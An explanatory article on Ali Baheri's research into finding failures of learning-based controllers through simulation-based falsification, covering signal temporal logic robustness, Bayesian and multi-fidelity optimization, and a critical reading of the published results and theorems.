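# Ali Baheri's work on finding failures in learning-based controllers with Bayesian optimization

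## How simulation is used to search for a controller's failures

Ali Baheri leads the Safe AI Lab at the Rochester Institute of Technology, where he is an assistant professor in the mechanical engineering department. He earned a doctorate in machine learning and control theory at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, then worked at the University of Michigan, at West Virginia University and, as a visiting scholar, at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. Part of his research concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favor those that earn more reward. These controllers may steer robots or cars. Proving that they are safe is hard, so engineers run them in simulation and look for conditions under which they fail. Realistic simulations are slow, and Baheri's work on testing mostly aims to find failures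 with less computing. His co-authors on the main papers are Zahra Shahrooei, now in his department, and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

### Falsification and proof

Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements under every condition, using a model of the system's inner workings. For a complex control system, the number of states quickly becomes too large for any computer to examine, a problem known as state explosion. In *BEACON* (2024), Yancosek and Baheri give this as a reason to test in simulation instead. Learned controllers are even harder to verify because many of them are neural networks. Analysts can sometimes prove properties of a small network from its weights, but networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this, as Corso, Moss and colleagues noted in *A Survey of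 Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

Falsification has the more modest aim of finding a case in which the system violates its specification, the formal statement of what the system must do or avoid. A setting of the test conditions that produces a violation is called a counterexample. The tester can treat the controller as a black box, choosing the conditions, running the simulation and watching what happens.

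A single counterexample shows that the system breaks its specification in the simulator. Whether the real machine would fail in the same way depends on how closely the simulator resembles it. Finding no counterexample does not prove that the system meets its specification. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that confidence grows with each additional test, but for a black box the number of tests needed to rule out failure may be infinite. They also distinguish falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how often failures occur. Falsification does not estimate how likely a counterexample is, so the one it finds may depend on a combination of conditions that rarely occurs.

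### Scoring a run

To automate the search, the tester has to write the specification in a form a computer can check. Researchers in this field mostly use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the speed is below 120". Testers combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and use temporal operators to specify whether a statement must hold "always", "eventually", or "until" another condition becomes true.

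A plain verdict of pass or fail gives a search little to go on. A car that peaks at 119 passes, and so does one that peaks at 60, although the first came much closer to trouble. STL therefore has a second, numerical reading, the robustness value, written ρ. It is positive when a run satisfies the specification and negative when the run violates it, and its size is the margin. For the speed limit, the margin at any moment is 120 minus the speed. The rules for compound statements are short:

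$$\rho(\text{not } \varphi) = -\rho(\varphi)$$

$$\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big)$$

$$\rho(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) = \max\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big)$$

$$\rho(\text{always } \varphi) = \min_{t}\, \rho(\varphi, t)$$

"And" takes the minimum of two values because both requirements hold only if the weaker one does. "Always" takes the minimum over time, which is the value at the worst moment of the run. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Suppose that at their closest they are 300 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically. "Less than 500" is then true by 200 feet, and "less than 100" is false by 150 feet, which counts as −150. "And" takes the smaller value, −150, and "not" reverses its sign, so the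 aircraft are safe by 150 feet.

Baheri's papers repeatedly use cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart on a track carries a pole on a free hinge and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. In *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) trained a cart-pole controller with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their specification requires that, throughout a run of up to 400 steps, the cart stay within 1 unit of the centre, its absolute momentum stay below 1, and the pole stay within 9 degrees (0.157 radians) of vertical.

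In an example run, the cart strays at most 0.6 from the centre, the momentum peaks at 0.7 and the pole tips to 10 degrees, or 0.1745 radians. The worst-case margins are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.017. The run's robustness is the smallest margin, −0.017, and because it is negative, the run's test conditions are a counterexample.

That minimum compares a distance, a momentum and an angle, even though they have different units. The angle margin can never exceed 0.157, while the other two can reach 1, so on many safe runs the score depends only on the pole's angle and gives the search no information about how near the cart came to its limit. For example, a safe run with margins of 0.4 for distance, 0.3 for momentum and 0.1 radians for the angle has a robustness of 0.1, from the angle. If the angle were measured in degrees, its margin would be 5.7, and the robustness would be 0.3, from the momentum. Zhang,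 Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. In their example, a requirement combines engine speed, in thousands of revolutions per minute, with road speed, in tens, and the larger quantity can completely mask the smaller one.

Changing a unit never changes the sign of a value, so every counterexample remains one. It can change how counterexamples rank by severity, though. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, treat a lower value as a more severe failure, so a cart 0.05 past its limit ranks as worse than a pole that tips two degrees (0.035 radians) too far. Dividing each quantity by its range would help, but the tester may not know the ranges in advance.

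### Choosing the next test

A tester can vary a set of conditions called the environment parameters, written **e**. The 2022 cart-pole study had seven: disturbances to the position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, plus the pole's mass, the pole's length and the force of each push. Two of the disturbances can exceed the specification's limits. The position disturbance ranges from −2 to 2 against a limit of 1, and the angle disturbance reaches 0.2 radians against a limit of 0.157. If the simulator adds these directly to the starting state, some runs violate the specification before the controller acts, and an engineer would learn little about the controller from them.

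Each setting of **e** produces a run, and each run has a robustness value, so the search becomes a minimization problem:

$$\mathbf{e}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{e}}\ \rho(\mathbf{e})$$

Any **e** for which ρ(**e**) is negative is a counterexample, and the one with the lowest value is the worst. There is no known formula for ρ(**e**), so the only way to learn its value at a point is to run the simulation there. Random sampling works but wastes runs when failures are rare. Bayesian optimization uses some extra computation between runs to fit a statistical model to all the results so far, then uses that model to pick the next test.

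The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the robustness at any untested setting and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. It rests on a kernel *k*(**e**, **e**′), a function that encodes how strongly the results at two settings should resemble each other. With the radial basis function kernel, which Baheri's group uses, the resemblance fades smoothly with distance. To predict the result at a new setting, the model first gives each past test a weight, and from the list of weights **w** and the past results **y** it computes a mean *m* and a variance *s*²:

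$$\mathbf{w} = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}$$

$$m = \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2 = k(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}) - \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{k}$$

Here **k** is the vector of kernel values between the new setting and each past test, *K* is the matrix of kernel values among the past tests, *I* is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the results. The mean is a weighted sum of past results. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks more when the past tests are more informative about the new setting.

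Suppose a single noiseless test gave a robustness of −0.3 and the prior variance is 1 everywhere. A nearby candidate, with a kernel value of 0.8 to the test, gets a predicted mean of −0.24 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A remote one, with a kernel value of 0.1, gets a mean of −0.03 and a variance of 0.99. Far from all tests, the mean approaches the prior mean, which Shahrooei and colleagues set to zero. Zero is also the border between safe and unsafe in this problem, so if all runs so far have been safe, the search tends to move toward unexplored regions.

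The tester still has to choose between a nearby setting that looks bad and a remote one where the model's prediction is very uncertain. An acquisition function makes this choice by scoring every candidate. One of the simplest, the lower confidence bound, is the predicted mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the candidate with the lowest score is tested next. With a multiple of 0.2, the nearby candidate above scores −0.36 and the remote one −0.23, so the search stays close to the known failure. With a multiple of 2, they score −1.44 and −2.02, so the remote setting is tested next.

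The multi-fidelity papers by Baheri's group use a different rule, entropy search. It keeps a probability distribution P over where the minimum **e**\* lies, and it picks the test that should reduce the entropy H of that distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, by the largest expected amount:

$$\alpha(\mathbf{e}) = H\big(P(\mathbf{e}^*)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H\big(P(\mathbf{e}^* \mid \rho(\mathbf{e}))\big)\big]$$

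Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) describe the full loop in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*. The program runs a few tests at random and fits the Gaussian process to their robustness values. It then finds the setting with the best acquisition score, which takes little computation because the score is an explicit formula. It simulates that setting, adds the result to the data and fits the model again. Their version stops at the first negative robustness value. Baheri's group runs a fixed number of rounds and counts every counterexample, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable.

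### Bayesian optimization before Baheri's papers

In 2017 Deshmukh and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to systems with high-dimensional inputs. Describing an input signal that changes over time takes several numbers, so a single test can easily have dozens of parameters, too many for an ordinary Gaussian process to cover well. They used random embeddings, in which the search takes place in a space with few dimensions and a random linear map turns each point into a full set of parameters. Ramezani and colleagues report that this did about as well as CMA-ES, an established evolutionary search, but they criticize the map because it often produces points outside the permitted range. The program then moves those points to the boundary, so the search tests the edges too often. Choosing the number of dimensions for the smaller space is also guesswork.

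Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, modelled each requirement with its own Gaussian process, then applied the minimum and maximum to the lower confidence bounds. The robustness of a single requirement tends to vary smoothly with the test conditions, but the minimum or maximum of several has kinks where one requirement takes over from another, and a standard Gaussian process fits kinks badly. On a toy problem, the maximum of a sine and a cosine, separate models found the right answer in about 5 rounds in all 15 trials. A single model took more than 35 rounds and missed the answer in 5 of the trials. Separate models also did better on mountain car, where a weak-engined car has to rock its way up a hill. For a controller trained by proximal policy optimization, the worst failure found had an average robustness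 of −0.54 with separate models, −0.39 with one model and −0.04 with random testing. The single model found fewer counterexamples for that controller than random testing did.

Shahrooei and colleagues say their work closely follows this formulation, but they model the robustness of the whole specification directly, without a separate process for each requirement. The cart-pole specification is a minimum of three requirements, so the function they model still has the kinks that Ghosh and colleagues warned about.

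The 2018 paper also proves that if the combined lower bound is above zero everywhere, the system is safe under all the tested conditions with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee requires knowing in advance a limit on how irregular each requirement's function can be, which is a strong assumption for a black box.

Ramezani and colleagues tried two newer variants. TuRBO fits its model only inside a trust region, a box around the best point so far that grows when the search finds better points and shrinks when it doesn't. πBO lets the tester state beforehand where failures probably lie, in this case near the edges of the input ranges. They also tested two methods that use no statistical model, a line search and a routine that alternates between corner points and random ones. Each method had 20 attempts at each problem, with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. The table gives the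 share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of simulations the successful attempts used.

| Benchmark requirement | Parameters | Plain Bayesian optimization | TuRBO (Thompson sampling) | πBO | Line search | Corners and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission, no. 7 | 40 | 0% | 100% (200) | 5% (645) | 100% (121) | 0% |
| F-16 aircraft | 3 | 25% (685) | 70% (515) | 60% (350) | 65% (530) | 5% (767) |
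| Neural-network controller | 12 | 100% (283) | 25% (445) | 35% (232) | 80% (253) | 100% (83) |

On the transmission problem, plain Bayesian optimization used up 20,000 simulations without finding a failure, while TuRBO needed about 200 per success. A tester who had only the plain method might have concluded that the system was safe. But TuRBO, which uses a trust region, did much worse than the plain method on the neural-network controller, where the failures are at the edges of the input ranges and the crude corner routine was fastest. The line search, which maintains no model, beat TuRBO on the transmission problem.

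These groups all tried to learn more from each simulation, but none of them made the simulation faster. Shahrooei and colleagues observed in 2024 that Deshmukh, Ghosh and Ramezani each ran Bayesian optimization directly on the full-fidelity simulator. If one run takes a minute, 1,000 runs take almost 17 hours, and the engineer has to start again whenever the controller changes. Baheri and his co-authors tried to reduce this time by moving some of the tests to a faster, less accurate simulator.

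## Combining cheap and expensive simulators, 2022 to 2023

### An adversary that moves between simulators

Baheri's first method for combining simulators, published in March 2022, used reinforcement learning instead of Bayesian optimization. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) trained an adversary, a program that acts inside the simulation and earns reward when the system under test fails. During training, their algorithm, MF-RL-falsify, switches the adversary between a simulator that takes little compute and an accurate one.

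The algorithm decides when to switch simulators by counting how often the adversary has tried each action in each state. Once the count for a state-action pair passes a threshold, the algorithm treats that pair as known. After ten known pairs in a row, training moves to the more accurate simulator. After five unknown pairs in a row, it can move back if the less accurate simulator also has little data at that point, so that the adversary explores where mistakes matter little. What the adversary learned in the more accurate simulator then replaces the less accurate simulator's estimates.

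Beard and Baheri took this two-way movement from Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, who used it to train a remote-controlled car. In one of their small examples, a learner had to find the best of five options, and the options that looked best in two less accurate simulators were poor in the most accurate one. The learner needed 100 samples from the most accurate simulator when it used that one alone, 80 with one-way transfer, and 60 when it could also return to a less accurate simulator to look for a new candidate. Both kinds of transfer used 240 samples across all three simulators, so being able to return moved 20 samples from the most accurate simulator to a less accurate one.

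MF-RL-falsify also discourages the adversary from repeating itself, since a learner that has found one reliable route to a failure tends to keep using it. Once every step of a route is known, the algorithm finds the step where the best action has the largest lead over the second best and deducts a fixed amount from the reward there. Repeated deductions eventually make another route more attractive.

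Beard and Baheri tested this on a 4-by-4 grid. The system under test headed for a goal by the nearest free cell, and the adversary tried to block it or collide with it. In the accurate simulator, some cells held puddles, where a move succeeded only 20% of the time. The less accurate one ignored them. They ran 25 trials for each of five penalty sizes, including zero, and compared the results with those of the same learner using only the accurate simulator.

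Early in training, the two-simulator version found up to six times as many failures per sample, because the single-simulator learner used its first samples from the expensive simulator to learn the basics. The advantage disappeared once both had converged. The largest penalty increased the number of failures found by up to 15%, while small penalties made little difference.

A grid this small has only 256 combinations of positions, so a learner can try nearly all of them. In a realistic system, a learner would stop long before convergence, so the early advantage might matter most. The experiment can't show whether that advantage would persist at that scale. The implementation handles only discrete problems, and its planning method, value iteration, is so slow that it limited the grid size and the number of trials. Beard and Baheri wrote that the technique needed further development before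 it could be a viable alternative to existing methods.

### One-way transfer

Beard and Baheri cited only one earlier multi-fidelity method for safety validation, and it passes information only from the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first let a reinforcement learner find a collision in a low-fidelity simulator, then used that collision as a demonstration in the high-fidelity one. Training there starts near the end of the demonstration, when a crash is close, and the starting point moves back in stages as the learner succeeds. If it moves back five times in a row without producing a failure, the program discards the demonstration as an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator.

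Their test case was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The table gives the number of simulation steps to the first failure. For the fourth column, the learner started from the policy it had trained in the cheap simulator.

| What the cheap simulator left out | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, fresh start | Expensive steps, policy reused | Expensive simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
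| Short time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Precision beyond one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| Tracking filter | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Laser-based perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

The number of steps in the slow simulator fell to between 4.7% and 44.1% of the baseline, but the steps in the fast simulator also take time. In the tracking case, 112,000 fast steps saved at most 42,050 slow ones, so the method saves time only if a slow step takes more than about 2.7 times as long as a fast one. The difference can be far larger with an industrial simulator. Koren and colleagues took 10 hours and 4,060 steps to find a failure on NVIDIA's DriveSim. At that pace, a search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

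They acknowledged a drawback of any method of this type. Some failures in the expensive simulator may have no close counterpart in the cheap one, so a search that starts from the cheap simulator's failures is less likely to find them. They considered this acceptable when the aim is to find one instructive failure, but potentially serious when the aim is to estimate how often a system fails.

Baheri intended this kind of testing for aircraft. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) proposed testing learned components in simulators of mixed fidelity before flight and monitoring them during flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, funded the work, and the group included engineers from Honeywell Aerospace and researchers from George Washington University. For the preflight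 tests, they named two tools, multi-fidelity reinforcement learning and multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization. This was a position paper, and the only results it cited for either tool came from the grid world.

### One statistical model for two simulators

Results for the Bayesian tool followed in December 2022, in the falsification paper that Shahrooei and colleagues presented at the 2023 European Control Conference. Their method has to predict what the accurate simulator would return from tests run mostly, or partly, somewhere else. They assume a simple relation between the two robustness values at any setting **e** of the test conditions:

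$$\rho_{\text{high}}(\mathbf{e}) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{low}}(\mathbf{e}) + g(\mathbf{e})$$

The constant η, which the program estimates from data, sets how strongly the accurate result follows the cheap one. The gap *g* is a Gaussian process of its own, independent of the cheap simulator's, and it covers whatever the constant misses. If the cheap robustness has kernel *k*\_low and the gap has kernel *k*\_gap, the two results are linked by

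$$\text{Cov}(\rho_{\text{low}}, \rho_{\text{high}}) = \eta\,k_{\text{low}}, \qquad \text{Var}(\rho_{\text{high}}) = \eta^2 k_{\text{low}} + k_{\text{gap}}$$

Suppose η is 0.9, the less accurate simulator's result has a prior variance of 1, and the gap has a variance of 0.19. The accurate simulator's result then has a prior variance of 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. A noiseless run of the less accurate simulator at some setting removes the 0.81 and leaves 0.19. If that run returns −0.3, the model predicts −0.27 for the accurate simulator, with about a 73% chance that the true value is negative. If η were 0.3 and the gap variance 0.91, the same run would remove only 9% of the variance.

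To fit the constant and the gap, the program needs to have run some settings in both simulators. The 2022 paper describes the cheap simulator's training data as a subset of the accurate one's, which would mean running the accurate simulator on every setting tried in the cheap one. Shahrooei and colleagues reversed this in 2024, making the accurate simulator's settings a subset of the cheap one's. The 2024 arrangement saves money by requiring fewer accurate runs, so the 2022 description was probably a slip.

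The next step is to choose a test and a simulator together. The entropy search score α now measures what a run in either simulator should reveal about the worst case in the accurate one, so a cheap run is informative only to the extent that the model connects the two. The program then divides each score by the simulator's cost λ and picks the highest result:

$$(\mathbf{e}, i) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{e},\,i}\ \frac{\alpha_i(\mathbf{e})}{\lambda_i}$$

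Suppose a run of the expensive simulator would yield 0.30 units of information and use 5 units of compute, while a run of the cheap one would yield 0.10 and use 1. The expensive run would yield 0.06 per unit of compute and the cheap run 0.10, so the program runs the cheap simulator. As cheap results accumulate, each new cheap run yields less information. If the yield drops to 0.05, the program runs the expensive simulator instead.

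Shahrooei and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first use of multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization for falsification, the search for counterexamples. The claim is narrow, because similar methods already existed for other purposes. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, had used entropy search to choose between a simulation and a physical experiment, also dividing information by effort. They pointed out that without the division, the program would always choose the physical experiment. They also used a cart-pole, but they were tuning its controller to perform well. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches*, proposed a similar rule for estimating the probability that a self-driving car would crash, with road tests, test tracks and computer simulation as the levels of fidelity.

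### Tests on three control tasks

The experiments used the standard exercises cart-pole, mountain car and lunar lander. In mountain car, the tester could vary the car's starting position and speed, the position of the goal, and the car's top speed and engine power. In a safe run, the car had to reach the goal soon or stay near the start, and keep its speed within 0.04 in either direction. In lunar lander, where a craft has to touch down gently on a pad, the tester could disturb the craft's position and velocity. In a safe run, the craft stayed near the centre line, tilted no more than 45 degrees and rotated no faster than 0.2 radians per second.

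The group trained the cart-pole and mountain car controllers with proximal policy optimization, and the lunar lander controller with deep deterministic policy gradient, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

They made two low-fidelity simulators for each task by degrading the accurate one. The first added noise to the simulated states to imitate poor sensors, and the second rounded the states of interest to two decimal places. They compared the method with standard Bayesian optimization on the accurate simulator and with random search, using 15 random seeds. The table gives the average lowest robustness value each method reached, where a more negative value means a worse failure.

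| Task | Multi-fidelity, noisy simulator | Multi-fidelity, rounded simulator | Standard Bayesian optimization | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −0.1023 | −0.1023 | −0.0994 | −0.0980 |
| Mountain car | −0.0535 | −0.0535 | −0.0514 | −0.0418 |
| Lunar lander | −0.3616 | −0.4920 | −0.5513 | −0.2910 |

On cart-pole, the methods hardly differ. Shahrooei and colleagues concluded that the multi-fidelity results were "more falsifying", but their lead over random search is 0.0043. If the pole's angle determines the score, that is a quarter of a degree. They gave no spread for these averages, so the difference may be due to chance. On mountain car, random search clearly does worse. On lunar lander, standard Bayesian optimization found much worse failures than the other methods, and using the noisy simulator made the multi-fidelity method's failures about a third less severe.

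The multi-fidelity method found more counterexamples than random search on all three tasks, and on cart-pole the version with the rounded simulator found the most of any method over 30 rounds. However, unlike MF-RL-falsify, the 2022 algorithm does not rerun counterexamples from the low-fidelity simulator in the accurate one, so some of them may exist only in the low-fidelity simulator. Noise makes this more likely if it enters the recorded states, because "always" scores a run by its worst moment, and a single bad reading can make a safe run look like a failure.

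The cart-pole scores are also hard to reconcile with the test as described. The position disturbance can be twice the permitted limit. If the simulator added it directly to the cart's starting point, 25 random tests would almost certainly include one that began at least 1.5 units from the centre and so scored −0.5 or lower, but random search averaged only −0.098. The code may apply the disturbance in some other way or combine the requirements differently. The 2022 text joins the three limits with "or", which would make the score the largest margin instead of the smallest, while the 2024 paper joins them with "and".

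### How much computing the method saved

Shahrooei and colleagues set the cost of an accurate run at 5 and of a cheap run at 1. They reported that the method reduced the number of accurate runs on cart-pole "by up to 20% and 10% on average" with the noisy and rounded simulators. The figures were 24% and 12% for mountain car, and 23% and 20% for lunar lander.

Read literally, a 20% reduction means that 80 of every 100 runs stay on the accurate simulator and 20 move to the less accurate one. With accurate runs weighted 5 and the others 1, the total is 80 × 5 + 20 × 1 = 420, against 500 for standard Bayesian optimization, a 16% reduction. The abstract, however, describes "much lower cost". If the 20% instead refers to the runs that remained on the accurate simulator, the total would be 20 × 5 + 80 × 1 = 180, a 64% reduction. The wording for cart-pole and mountain car favours the first reading.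 For lunar lander, the paper reports "dramatically fewer" accurate runs "at roughly 23% and 20%", which could mean either.

Figures from their 2024 paper help to choose between the two. Looking back on the earlier experiments, they reported that the multi-fidelity method had found 3.31 times as many counterexamples as standard Bayesian optimization on cart-pole for the same cost, and 1.5 times as many on lunar lander. Suppose every run is equally likely to find a counterexample under both methods. The advantage at equal cost then comes entirely from cheaper runs, and each reading predicts a different size for it:

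| Task | Predicted if the percentages are runs moved | Predicted if they are runs remaining | Reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 2.8 to 3.6 times | 3.31 times |
| Lunar lander | about 1.2 times | 2.6 to 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The cart-pole figure fits the second reading well. Under the first, each multi-fidelity run would have had to find about three times as many counterexamples as a standard run. The lunar lander figure falls between the two predictions, closer to the first. The experiments in the 2024 paper point toward the second reading for both tasks, since the two-simulator method made 23.3% of its cart-pole runs and 27.2% of its lunar lander runs on the accurate simulator. However, those experiments used different simulators and costs. The larger saving seems more likely, at least for cart-pole. This is an inference from published totals, and counting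 the runs at each level with the group's released code would settle the question.

Both percentages assume that the accurate simulator takes five times as much computation as a less accurate one, a ratio nobody had measured. The less accurate simulators were the accurate one with noise or rounding added, so they computed the same physics and would have taken about as long to run. The experiments therefore probably saved very little computing time, but they show how the search would behave if a faster simulator had those errors. In 2024 Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the ratios by hand, "without any systematic measurement", and replaced them with measured ones.

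Later work with separately built simulators suggests that the 5 to 1 ratio was optimistic for some driving tests. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired the detailed driving simulators CARLA and BeamNG with much simpler ones, which ran tests only 1.8 to 4 times as fast. At those ratios, moving 80% of the runs to the simpler simulator would save 36% to 60% of the time, and moving 20% would save 9% to 15%.

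Their method also chooses a simulator for each test, but it uses a classifier, trained on scenarios run in both simulators, to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. It sends a scenario to the less detailed simulator only when agreement is likely, because missing a real failure does more harm than raising a false alarm. Compared with testing in the detailed simulator alone, Sorokin and colleagues made 31% fewer detailed runs and found 2.1 times as many failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

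## Tuning the simulator and narrowing the search, 2023 to early 2024

### Why Baheri studies fidelity

In the 2022 methods, the tester picked the simulators in advance and the algorithm only selected which one to run next. Baheri then began working on a search that would also adjust the low-fidelity simulator. In *Safety Validation of Learning-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the abstract of a talk for new faculty at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he wrote that the long-term aim of his research was to understand the role of simulator fidelity in safety validation and robot learning.

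In *Exploring the role of simulator fidelity in the safety validation*, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2023, Baheri (2023) argued that a low-fidelity simulator may be too imprecise to reveal subtle failures, while an accurate one may require too many resources for extensive testing. He described his group's earlier methods as reactive because they changed fidelity only in response to the search. He wanted to optimize the fidelity settings while searching for failures.

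In the same article, Baheri put the computational savings of the 2022 method at up to 24%. This supports the reading that 24% of the runs moved to the low-fidelity simulator, which would cut total computation by only 19%. It counts against the larger saving that the group's 2024 figures suggest.

### Two nested searches

Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, had set out the theory in May. They write *f* for the simulator's fidelity settings, which might include its time step or the detail of its sensor models. An inner loop does ordinary falsification at a given setting, looking for the environment with the lowest robustness:

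$$\mathbf{e}^*(f) = \arg\min_{\mathbf{e}}\ \rho(\mathbf{e}; f)$$

An outer loop adjusts *f* so that the cheap simulator's trajectories, ξ\_low, match the accurate simulator's, ξ\_high. It adds up the mismatch ℓ over a sample of tasks *i* and test conditions *j*:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \ell\big(\xi_{\text{high}}^{ij},\ \xi_{\text{low}}^{ij}(f)\big)$$

The mismatch could be the mean squared difference between the two trajectories. Baheri and Kochenderfer wanted the loops to help each other. The inner loop would find the regions where the controller fails, and the outer loop would make the low-fidelity simulator more accurate there.

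The second formula doesn't do this, because it doesn't include **e**\*(*f*), the inner loop's result. The outer loop could finish without any falsification. In the magazine article, Baheri describes the outer loop as comparing failure trajectories, which would connect the two. But if a poor setting hides a failure in the low-fidelity simulator, the inner loop may never find it, and nothing would then prompt the outer loop to correct that setting.

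The formula also leaves out running time. If the faster simulator can be given the same settings as the accurate one, the mismatch at those settings is zero, so the outer loop would choose them and save no time.

### What the six theorems assume

Baheri and Kochenderfer ran no experiments. They supported the framework with six theorems, several of which assume most of what they conclude.

In Theorem 1, Baheri and Kochenderfer state that robustness is Lipschitz continuous with respect to the environment, and that the mismatch is Lipschitz continuous with respect to the trajectories. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. The theorem also assumes these same two inequalities as hypotheses, and the proof argues only that they are plausible. Both can fail. A squared difference satisfies the condition only if the trajectories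 stay within bounds, because it grows ever more steeply. Robustness can jump when a tiny change in the test conditions turns a near miss into a collision, and the group later conceded that robustness values are not continuous.

According to Theorem 2, the joint search converges to an optimal solution. The proof assumes that each loop reaches a stationary point, where the function is locally flat, but such a point may be only a local minimum. For example, if the robustness function has local minima of 0.1 and −0.5, the search could converge to the first and miss the counterexample at the second.

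Theorem 3 bounds how much a change of fidelity can alter a run's robustness:

$$|\rho(\mathbf{e}; f_1) - \rho(\mathbf{e}; f_2)| \le C\,\lVert f_1 - f_2\rVert$$

The proof relies on Theorem 1 for this smoothness in *f*, but the theorem covers only smoothness in **e**. The bound would be useful if someone could estimate *C*. With *C* = 2 and a low-fidelity setting 0.1 away from the accurate one, the two robustness values could differ by at most 0.2. Every low-fidelity run that scored below −0.2 would then be a real counterexample, without further checking. For an on-off setting such as shadows, a constant always exists, but it may be too large to be useful.

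Theorem 4 defines a sensitivity function as the derivative of the worst robustness with respect to *f*, which assumes that this derivative exists. It may not exist where the worst case switches from one environment to another.

Theorem 5 gives the total number of samples as *N* = *nK*₁*K*₂, where *n* is the number of samples per iteration and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of inner and outer iterations. It assumes strong convexity, which implies a single minimum, but falsification needs global search because there may be many minima. To choose *n*, Baheri and Kochenderfer use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random samples is likely to stray from its true value. However, they use the Lipschitz constant where the inequality requires the range of the samples. For a constant of 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives 738 samples per iteration,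 or 442,800 in total with 30 inner and 20 outer iterations.

Theorem 6 bounds the cumulative regret of Bayesian optimization in the outer loop, meaning its total shortfall against the best setting, by a multiple of √*T* after *T* rounds. The average shortfall per round would then shrink toward zero, but the proof defines regret as the best setting's loss minus the chosen setting's loss. The best setting has the lowest loss, so this difference is never positive and the bound holds however badly the search performs. Reversing the sign would make the bound meaningful, but the proof would need reworking.

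### Learning the settings by experiment

Kochenderfer also co-authored *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023), which learned fidelity settings in practice. The study used a commercial 3D driving simulator from Applied Intuition to test a car with a camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The simulator had 16 fidelity settings, including its update rate, shadows, camera noise and viewing distance. The 13 discrete settings alone allow 128,000 combinations, far too many for the 2022 method, which would treat each one as a separate simulator.

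They avoided this by assuming that each setting affects the result independently. Choosing each setting then becomes a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the program learns by trial which of several options works best. In each training round, the program picks one of eight crash scenarios, draws test conditions and fidelity settings, and runs the scenario in both the accurate and the adjustable simulator. The settings count as a success if both simulators produce the same result and the adjustable one takes no more than a chosen fraction of the accurate one's time. The test conditions count as a success if the car fails in the accurate simulator.

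The program keeps a probability distribution for the success rate of each value. Suppose turning shadows off has had 12 successes and 4 losses, and leaving them on has had 3 successes and 7 losses. The most likely success rates are 75% and 30%. The program draws a random rate from each distribution and uses the value with the higher draw, a rule called Thompson sampling. It usually turns shadows off, but it sometimes leaves them on in case the early results were misleading.

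After 500 training rounds, Schlichting and colleagues ran 100 evaluations for each time limit. Their baseline drew test conditions at random and used only the accurate simulator.

| Time limit, as a share of the accurate run | Runs that found a real failure | Average relative running time | Failures per unit of time, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 41% | 0.26 | 9.32 |
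| 0.3 | 74% | 0.25 | 17.99 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.22 | 7.86 |

The best result is an 18-fold speedup, but only about a factor of four comes from faster simulation. The rest comes from choosing test conditions that lead to failure 74% of the time instead of 17%, and a good search on the accurate simulator could have achieved some of that gain. The drop from 74% to 41% at the looser limit is odd, because the program learns the test conditions only from the accurate simulator's results. The table gives one figure per limit with no measure of spread, so chance may explain part of the drop.

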